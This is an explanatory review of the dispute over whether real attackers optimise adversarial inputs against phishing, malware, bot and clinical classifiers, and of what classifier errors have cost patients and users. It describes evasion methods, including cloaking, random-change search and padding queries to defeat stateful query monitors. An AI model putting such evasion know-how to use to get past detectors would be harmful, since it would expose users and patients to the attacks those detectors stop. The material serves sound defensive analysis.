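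Lucas, Pai and colleagues note that malware detection in practice combines several kinds of analysis, and that an attacker has to evade each of them. The benefit of combining them depends on how often they miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 5% if half of the attacks that evade one also evade the other. A second model trained on the same features may therefore add little, while a sandbox provides different evidence. However, some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox.

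Another simple defence is to set every byte that a program never runs to zero before classifying the program. This greatly weakens attacks that add such bytes and reduces accuracy only slightly, though an attacker may be able to disguise which bytes run.

An antivirus vendor can react fastest. Cylance dated its fix for the 2019 bypass three days after Skylight published its report. A hospital should check that a new version of a clinical model is safe for patients before switching to it, but its staff can examine the patient and need not rely on the record. Social networks have less certain evidence about who runs an account, but they can slow an attacker down. If a new account may follow only 20 people a day, an attack that needs 47 links from each account takes at least three days, during which other users may report the accounts.

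Most of a hospital's safeguards are designed to stop an outsider or a single dishonest employee. If the hospital itself inflates its bills, the insurer has to check them, and it usually sees the billing codes but not the patient. It can ask for test results and prescriptions that support an expensive diagnosis, or compare the hospital's coding with that of hospitals with similar patients.

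## Do real attackers use adversarial examples? The dispute from 2018 to 2026

Most defences have a drawback, such as lower accuracy, longer training or extra work for staff. Whether a defence is worth using depends partly on how often anyone carries out the attacks it is meant to stop, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2018.

People on different sides of this dispute do not always mean the same thing by "adversarial example". In the broad sense, it is any input designed to make a model fail, including a misspelled insult. In the narrow sense, it is an input that the attacker has optimised against a model, using the model's gradients, its scores or a substitute model. Nobody doubts that criminals disguise things from classifiers, as spammers did before 2004. The dispute is about whether criminals optimise their inputs, and whether defenders should prepare for optimised attacks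 even if criminals don't use them.

### Who has to make small changes

Most research on adversarial images assumes that the attacker starts from a random picture and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers have to follow these rules, and sorted attackers by what limits them.

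| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match |
| Produce something that looks or sounds innocent | Someone hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Deliver a certain message or a working program | Spammers and malware authors |
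| Nothing in particular | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces |

People who stream films and matches illegally evade copyright filters by making large, obvious changes that their viewers don't mind, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen.

A common example in the image literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

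They exempted some older work on spam and malware from this criticism because it had described realistic attackers. But they objected to two papers on malware defences, one by Grosse and colleagues, that assumed the attacker would change only a few features of a given file. Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt the whole program, and they consider the classifier's features only when doing so helps them.

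Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy makes this attack more likely to succeed. For example, unmodified malware would have evaded Sec-SVM, the hardened Android classifier, about three times as often as it would have evaded DREBIN.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with part of this argument. An ordinary error rate doesn't show how easy the errors are to find, whether other models share them, or whether an attacker can repeat them. He proposed weighing accuracy on normal inputs against accuracy under attack, according to how often attackers are likely to be present. If a defence loses a percentage points on normal inputs and gains b points on attacked ones, it reduces total errors when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

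a / (a + b).

With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 38, the break-even share is 5%. The paper gives 7.1% for one image defence. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they rarely are in a hospital, but it makes the choice of defence depend largely on how often real attacks occur.

### Cheap tricks in phishing

The best evidence about criminals comes from phishing, where a fake web page imitates a company's login page to steal passwords. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, began their study after a seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or used gradients. (The database includes the 2019 antivirus bypass,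 but that was a demonstration by researchers.)

They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group, the researchers found deliberate disguises such as blurred logos, cropped images and misspelled names. These tricks are decades old, and attackers can devise them without computing gradients.

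However, this sample contained pages close to the detector's decision boundary, so it would have missed the most successful optimised attacks. An attacker who optimises with some margin, as in the high-confidence attack on Android apps, ends up with a page that the detector confidently labels harmless, and no expert would have seen it. The study shows that simple tricks sometimes work, but it cannot show that nobody uses better ones, and the researchers' slides end with the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

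In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with reported phishing pages rather than pages that a detector had classified with low confidence. From July 2021 to July 2023, they collected 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands. They then ran the pages through seven detectors that compare a page's logo or appearance with the real brand's. The detectors did noticeably worse than on the cleaner datasets their developers had used. One caught 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

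Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages lacked an element that the detector needed, such as the logo or the login form. Others closely resembled legitimate pages in the features the detector compares, and others had simple changes, such as a logo in a different colour. A missing logo may be a deliberate disguise or careless work, and one can't tell which from the page alone. The researchers also tested gradient-based changes to logos, but they made those changes themselves.

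A phisher must also deceive people, not only the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed web pages to 470 people and asked which were phishing. Real phishing pages that had got past the security company's detector were easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page that evaded their own detector. Three kinds deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did, but pages with added typos were easier to spot. Participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

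Real phishers had therefore used disguises that lost them some victims, although better ones were available. This fits the view that they guess, but it also means they could improve.

### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers prefer simple tricks because they take less money and labour. In a 2021 contest, teams had to evade a phishing detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack was more efficient by query count, although it may have taken far more of people's time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted labour.

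Suppose a simple disguise costs $1 per page and gets 10% of pages past the detector, so each success costs $10. If an optimised attack costs $30 per page and works 90% of the time, each success costs about $33, and a sensible criminal uses the simple disguise. But if the vendor improves its detector until the simple disguise works only 2% of the time, each success with it costs $50, and the optimised attack becomes cheaper. Attackers may be avoiding gradients partly because easier methods still get past detectors. If so, the finding may not last once detectors improve.

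### The system around the model

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block mass activity, including the repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. The system uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which part of a message led to that decision.

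Eykholt and colleagues criticised the attack on hospital access logs for giving staff knowledge they would not have, and they make the same complaint about the field. Papers typically start with an attacker who already has the model or can query it without limit, although gaining that access is often the hardest part of a real intrusion. In these papers, defences must also work without the help of passwords, monitoring or staff who respond to alarms.

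To show what monitoring could add, they attacked an image classifier 100 times using only its output scores. Every attempt succeeded, after an average of 63 queries. Consecutive queries were nearly identical, so they added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50. It caught the attacker in 76 of the 100 attempts, and in 87 when the classifier was also adversarially trained. It raised no false alarms in a separate test on ordinary data, including 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

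The attacker can mix in innocent queries until the earlier ones drop out of the monitor's memory. Eykholt and colleagues confirm that this works, but it requires extra queries, and an attacker who underestimates the size of the memory gets caught. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) had already challenged monitors of this type, including the one Eykholt and colleagues used. Monitors may also raise more false alarms in malware detection than they do with photographs, because honest customers submit many nearly identical versions of the same program.

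A monitor can't detect an attacker's work on a substitute model or a copy of the product installed at home, so the argument is weakest for products that anyone can buy.

### Reasons to test for the worst case

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven. Many of the defences only made the gradient useless to standard attacks and left the model's errors in place. A defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, and a record of past incidents could not have revealed these faults.

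Eykholt and colleagues reply that this standard has made reviewers reject defences on suspicion alone. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two major security conferences in 2023. The imbalance might also mean that good defences are harder to build than attacks.

Another argument for worst-case testing is that software can do the optimising. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, points out that this lets attackers produce adversarial examples on a large scale. Once someone has written the tool, others can use it without understanding it. Even *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which advises companies to manage the risk in other ways, identifies automated discovery of weaknesses as the main worry.

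Attackers may not need gradients to create adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the sceptics by assuming that an attacker searches by making random changes instead. It is reasonable to assume that attackers could do this, but the assumption isn't evidence that they do.

Attackers also need less access to a model when examples made for another model fool it. The altered logos that Ji and colleagues made for one phishing detector also fooled others. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but attacks on real cloud image services do worse because of common mistakes in how researchers measure them.

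The last argument is that criminals adapt to whatever stops them. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the companies' security layers. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website hides its malicious content from automated visitors. Cloaking takes skill and planning, but it targets the scanner that collects the page. A better classifier would not help if the scanner never collected the malicious content.

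### The record of incidents

MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes both crimes and researchers' demonstrations. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four of its cases, and only one was a crime.

| Case | Who was responsible | Did they optimise against a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left code and passwords on an exposed server | Researchers found the leak | No; the leak would have made an attack possible |
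| Proofpoint's email filter revealed its scores in message headers | Researchers | Yes, against a substitute trained on those scores |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | The company's own researchers | Yes, against a substitute |
| A Chinese facial recognition system used in tax administration | Two fraudsters, from 2018 | No; they fed it realistic fake faces |

In the Chinese case, the fraudsters turned photographs into moving faces and fed them to the system through a modified phone. They then issued false tax invoices through a shell company. The faces were adversarial examples in the broad sense, but the fraudsters made them lifelike, just as they would to deceive a person, and could try as often as they liked.

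Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) report in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that the Proofpoint case became the first entry in the US National Vulnerability Database for an exploited weakness in a machine-learning system. They warned that American courts disagreed about whether breaking a service's terms of use could count as hacking, and that this might discourage researchers from copying or testing live models. Some weaknesses may therefore not have been demonstrated.

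For malware, every confirmed case of optimisation in this record is the work of researchers. Criminals constantly change their files, and Gilmer and colleagues mention viruses that encrypt themselves differently each time. Such changes defeat many detectors, whether or not they use machine learning, so they don't show that the author was targeting a particular classifier.

The evidence from social networks suggests that copyright pirates, spammers and people who post abuse use ordinary disguises. The description of Facebook's system explains its defences but not how the operators of fake accounts respond, so it doesn't show whether any of them choose links by attacking a copy of a bot detector, as researchers do in academic attacks.

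None of these sources records a confirmed attack on a deployed model of patient records. None of the four ATLAS cases involves such an attack, the 2022 search of the AI Incident Database found no attack of this kind in any field, and in 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a false diagnosis code looks like a clerical error or ordinary upcoding, and an investigator would have little reason to ask whether someone chose it to mislead a model.

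Other organisations may not notice attacks either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an industry interview study, found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on their models, and one respondent called the subject "futuristic". *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) used interviews with practitioners and reports evidence from them of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners about incidents that had not reached the press and concluded that attacks on models were less common than other security incidents. Some real attacks are evidently missing from public databases, but neither the 2021 nor the 2022 study establishes that the attackers optimised anything.

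Later papers have added less evidence than you might expect from their number. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, repeats that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade detection, citing a 2022 search by Apruzzese and colleagues. Its other reasons for doubting such attacks are specific to the field: outsiders cannot see or query these detectors, and the features of network traffic constrain one another.

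### Whether language models have made evasion cheaper

Language models could make optimised attacks more worthwhile by reducing labour, the expense that mattered in the phishing contest. A criminal who lacks an expert's knowledge of web pages or programs might get some of it from a model. In the earlier example, the optimised attack becomes the better choice once its cost falls from $30 to below $9 per page.

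The phishing data cannot show whether this has happened. The security company's pages date from July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the collection by Ji and colleagues ends in July 2023. Neither study recorded how long a page took to make or which tools its author used.

Reports that criminals use language models would not by themselves show that evading detection has become easier. A model can help someone write a convincing email, translate it into ten languages or produce more malware without making any single item harder to detect. The extra volume still helps the attacker. If a detector misses 1% of malicious files, someone who produces 10,000 files instead of 1,000 gets about 100 past it instead of 10, even though the detector is no easier to fool. To show that evasion itself has become easier, a report would have to compare the time and money spent per success with and without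 a language model, against the same detector.

### What would change each side's mind

The sceptics would have to revise their position if investigators found a criminal's tool that contained a substitute model, or a log of many similar queries followed by a successful attack. One such case would disprove the claim that no real attacker optimises, but it would take a pattern of cases to show that defenders should prioritise the threat. Ideally, those cases would include losses that simpler tricks would not have caused.

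Vendors could test the other side's view by auditing the malicious inputs that their models had confidently passed. They could identify these inputs from victims' reports, sandbox tests or later investigations, without relying on the model's uncertainty. If vendors found only ordinary disguise over years of such audits, even after detectors had learned to catch the common tricks, the case for expensive worst-case defences would be much weaker.

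For health records, an insurer could look at the scores from its fraud detector. Suppose it investigates claims that score above 0.80. If providers ignore the detector, about as many claims should score just below 0.80 as just above it. If 3,000 claims score between 0.78 and 0.80 but only 1,000 score between 0.80 and 0.82, some providers have probably learned where the threshold is. The insurer would then have to check those claims against the patients' test results and prescriptions, because honest providers also learn which claims get refused.

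## What errors have cost patients, computer users and account holders, 2010 to 2026

Almost all the documented harm from wrong labels comes from ordinary errors rather than attacks. Because so few attacks have been confirmed, these errors are the best available guide to what a successful attack could do, though an imperfect one. Unlike ordinary errors, an attack can target a chosen victim, and the attacker can repeat an error that works.

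### Which error the attacker wants

A classifier with two labels can make two kinds of mistake, and attackers differ in which one they want.

| Attacker | Wanted error | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Malware author | A malicious file labelled harmless | The computer's owner |
| Provider who upcodes | A patient who looks sicker than they are | The insurer, and the patient if a doctor later trusts the entry |
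| Someone who wants to harm a patient | A sick patient who looks well | The patient |
| Bot operator | A bot labelled human | The people it deceives or spams |
| Someone targeting a rival | A person labelled a bot | The rival |

Lowering the alarm threshold makes it harder for malware authors and bot operators to avoid detection, but easier for anyone who wants to trigger a false alarm.

### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

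Suppose an antivirus product scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it detects 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it catches 990 malicious files, misses 10 and raises 999 false alarms. Slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong, although it labels 99.9% of all files correctly.

In general, if π is the share of malicious files, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

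πd / [πd + (1 − π)f].

With ten times as many malicious files, the same product would raise 9,900 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be correct even though the product is no better.

If attackers disguise 500 of the 1,000 malicious files well enough to escape detection, the product misses 505 files instead of 10, but its overall accuracy falls only from 99.90% to 99.85%. Alerts drop from 1,989 to 1,494, which an analyst could easily mistake for a decline in malware.

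These counts weight every mistake equally, even though a false alarm on a file that every copy of Windows needs can stop thousands of computers, while one on a program that three people use is only a nuisance.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it is a leading cause of death in hospital. Early antibiotics save lives, so many American hospitals use software that warns staff which patients are at risk. One of the most widely used models, made by the health-record software company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

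*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

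Most of the correct alerts probably made little difference. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 843 cases, which is one useful warning for every 38 flagged stays.

Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis and its timing. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model's first version at different hospitals found AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83.

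Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after the switch. For each system, they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

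| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Flagged visits that involved sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were false there than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

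The 60% detection rate excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model detected about 42% of cases there.

The nurse or doctor who acts on the score can catch a false alarm by examining the patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses and short team meetings for this purpose. They also suggest silencing repeat alerts for a patient for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. A missed case is harder to catch because staff get no alert and have to notice the illness themselves, as they did before such models existed.

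The harm from a missed case is less certain. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. A missed alert delays treatment only if the alert would have led staff to act sooner, and the 2021 results suggest that staff often treat sepsis promptly without one. Neither validation study measured whether the model's errors led to deaths.

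An attacker who lowered one patient's score would add one miss to the many that already occur, so the hospital would have little reason to suspect tampering. Raising many patients' scores would instead cause false alarms. If the number of false alarms at Michigan doubled, the share of correct alerts would fall from 13% to 7%, and staff who already ignore some alerts might ignore more. Either attacker would need to know the local settings, because the threshold was 14 at Michigan and between 29 and 37 at the other three systems. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert only at Michigan.

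### The antivirus update that disabled Windows

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update with a new description of a virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The description also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs in order to run. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, confirmed the false alarm on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3.

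After a faulty McAfee update, the antivirus software quarantined a file, and computers began restarting over and over. The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported that police departments and hospitals in the United States were among those affected. McAfee withdrew the update and later released a corrected one, but the faulty update had also cut off the computers' network access.

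DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that many companies used a central McAfee tool to update all their computers at once, which seems to have spread the faulty file faster. The tool could not deliver the correction because the affected computers were no longer connected, so technicians had to reach them some other way.

McAfee put the share of affected corporate customers at 0.5%, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. That figure counts customers, each of which could have thousands of computers. McAfee also said that the update had passed its quality testing, as eWEEK's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reports, and that companies were safe if they had left a scanning option off, its default setting.

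The fault was in a signature, a pattern written to match a known virus, not in a trained model. A trained model that wrongly flagged the same file would have had the same effect if the software quarantined it automatically. An evasion attack is an unlikely way to cause this, since the attacker would have to alter a Windows file on other people's computers. A more likely way would be to poison a vendor's training data so that a model learned to treat a common file as malicious.

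The incident also helps explain why antivirus vendors insist on very low false alarm rates, even though this lets more malware through. A hardened classifier that catches more disguised files but occasionally flags part of the operating system would do most customers more harm than good.

### When malware gets through

The harm from malware that a detector misses depends on what the malware does. Ransomware, which attackers use to lock an organisation's files and demand payment for unlocking them, has the best-measured effects on patients.

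*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks to Medicare claims. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34% to 38%. This is a relative increase, so if 3 patients in 100 would normally have died, about 4 in 100 died.

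In the working-paper version of their study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. They compared each attacked hospital, before and during the attack, with hospitals in the same state but a different local market, because neighbouring hospitals take in diverted patients and would have distorted the comparison. Hospital size and location partly predicted which hospitals criminals attacked, but nothing the researchers measured predicted when. This makes it more likely that the attacks caused the extra deaths.

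*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimated total from this research is 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month, counting only Medicare patients.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals also strain other hospitals nearby. In May 2021, ransomware disrupted four hospitals in San Diego County for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two nearby emergency departments that were working normally.

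| Measure at the two nearby departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The median time to a brain scan for stroke patients was 18 minutes during the attack and 19 before it. The study had no comparison group in another region, and the number of patients per day stayed high after the attack ended, so part of the increase may have had other causes.

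Researchers dispute whether an attack on one hospital causes deaths at neighbouring hospitals. McGlave and colleagues' Medicare study found no rise in mortality among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues describe a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which the share of patients at neighbouring facilities who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% during an attack. Both findings can be true, because a delay of minutes matters far more in a cardiac arrest than in most admissions. But the cardiac-arrest result comes from a single attack, while the Medicare study covers dozens.

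A short interruption seems to do much less harm. The WannaCry ransomware attack, which spread through Britain's National Health Service in May 2017, ended within a day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals. Dameff and colleagues note that the same analysis found no difference in mortality.

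An attack on a supplier can be as serious as one on a hospital. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, and BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that one hospital trust named a long wait for a blood test result among several factors in a patient's death. Cyber Daily reports an official count of 170 patients harmed, most of them classed as "low harm".

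Public counts of such incidents are incomplete. Van Alstin's *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* describes an American analysis which found that hospitals do not report some of these disruptions to the federal government.

None of this shows that a malware classifier failed. McGlave and colleagues say that ransomware usually gets in through phishing emails or known software flaws, and they had no data on whether a detector had scanned the malicious file. They also note that many attacks caused little or no disruption. The mortality figures therefore describe what can happen when malware disables a hospital, and very few missed files lead to that.

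Ransomware is also a poor model for tampering with records, because staff know at once that their computers are down and switch to paper. Staff get no such warning when someone enters a false allergy or alters a blood result, although this would normally affect one patient rather than a whole hospital.

### Mislabelled accounts

The same arithmetic applies to bot detection. On a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, 9% of them bots (about the share in the TwiBot-22 samples used to test attacks on bot detectors), a classifier that catches 80% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of people would flag 72,000 bots and 45,500 people. If only 1% of accounts were bots, it would flag 8,000 bots and 49,500 people. Suspending every flagged account would then remove about six people for each bot.

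Classifiers in real use can be unreliable in ways that a single accuracy figure does not show. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, then the bot classifier researchers used most, on 4,134 accounts known to be bots or people. It did worse on German accounts than on English ones. Its scores also changed during the three-month test, so the same account could be classed as a bot one week and a person another. These errors also distorted research, because many studies had used Botometer to estimate how much of a political debate was automated.

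Someone who loses an account can lose contacts, photographs and, if they sell through it, their income. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives them at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not use automation alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Platforms normally have to explain a suspension, but not when it is for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so a person whom a classifier mistakes for a spam bot may never learn why they lost their account.

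The Act also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are easy to misread as error rates. Suppose a platform suspends 100,000 accounts, 5,000 owners complain, and it restores 1,500 accounts. It has reversed 30% of the challenged decisions but only 1.5% of all suspensions. The true share of wrongful suspensions could be well above 1.5%, because many people give up without complaining, but it is probably below 30%, because people with a good case are more likely to complain.

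Someone who gets a rival's account suspended may achieve their aim even if the suspension is later reversed. A candidate whose account is restored the week after an election could not use it to reach voters just before the vote.

The harm from missing a bot is the hardest of these to measure. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter before the 2016 American election by linking survey answers to the posts respondents could have seen. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that most heavily exposed users already identified strongly as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

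Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian efforts probably helped to elect Donald Trump. Her case rests largely on stolen emails, which changed what journalists covered and what the candidates had to answer for. The Twitter study does not test the effect of those emails, and it covers only one platform and one election. A bot detector would not have stopped the emails. The evidence gives little reason to assume that each undetected political bot changes votes, but spam and fraud by fake accounts can do harm without changing anyone's opinion.

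### How the harms compare

| | Patient records | Malware detection | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for sepsis; longer for a false diagnosis | Minutes to hours once an update or an infection spreads | Immediate for a suspension; gradual for an influence campaign |
| Number affected | Usually one patient; many if the model itself is at fault | From one computer to every customer with the same file | One account, or thousands if a classifier has a systematic fault |
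| Reversibility | Staff can correct a record, but not always the effects of late or wrong treatment | Vendors can correct a detector quickly; repairing computers takes longer, and a hospital outage can cost lives | Platforms can restore an account, but not the time and audience it lost |
| Right of appeal | Patients can ask for a correction but seldom know that a model scored them | Users and software makers can report a false alarm to the vendor | A legal right in the EU; elsewhere it often depends on the platform's rules |

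Errors in malware detection could cause the most sudden, widespread damage, because one decision reaches so many computers. An error in a hospital usually affects fewer people but is more likely to be irreversible. A clinician reviews the score before acting on it, but that protection weakens as false alarms accumulate, or if the hospital lets software act on a score without human approval.

Appeals help only people who know that a system has made a decision about them, which in practice means people it has wrongly flagged. A patient whose sepsis the model missed has no alert to contest, and a computer owner has no reason to complain about a file that the antivirus product passed. An appeals process therefore does not hinder malware authors or most bot operators, who aim to go unnoticed.
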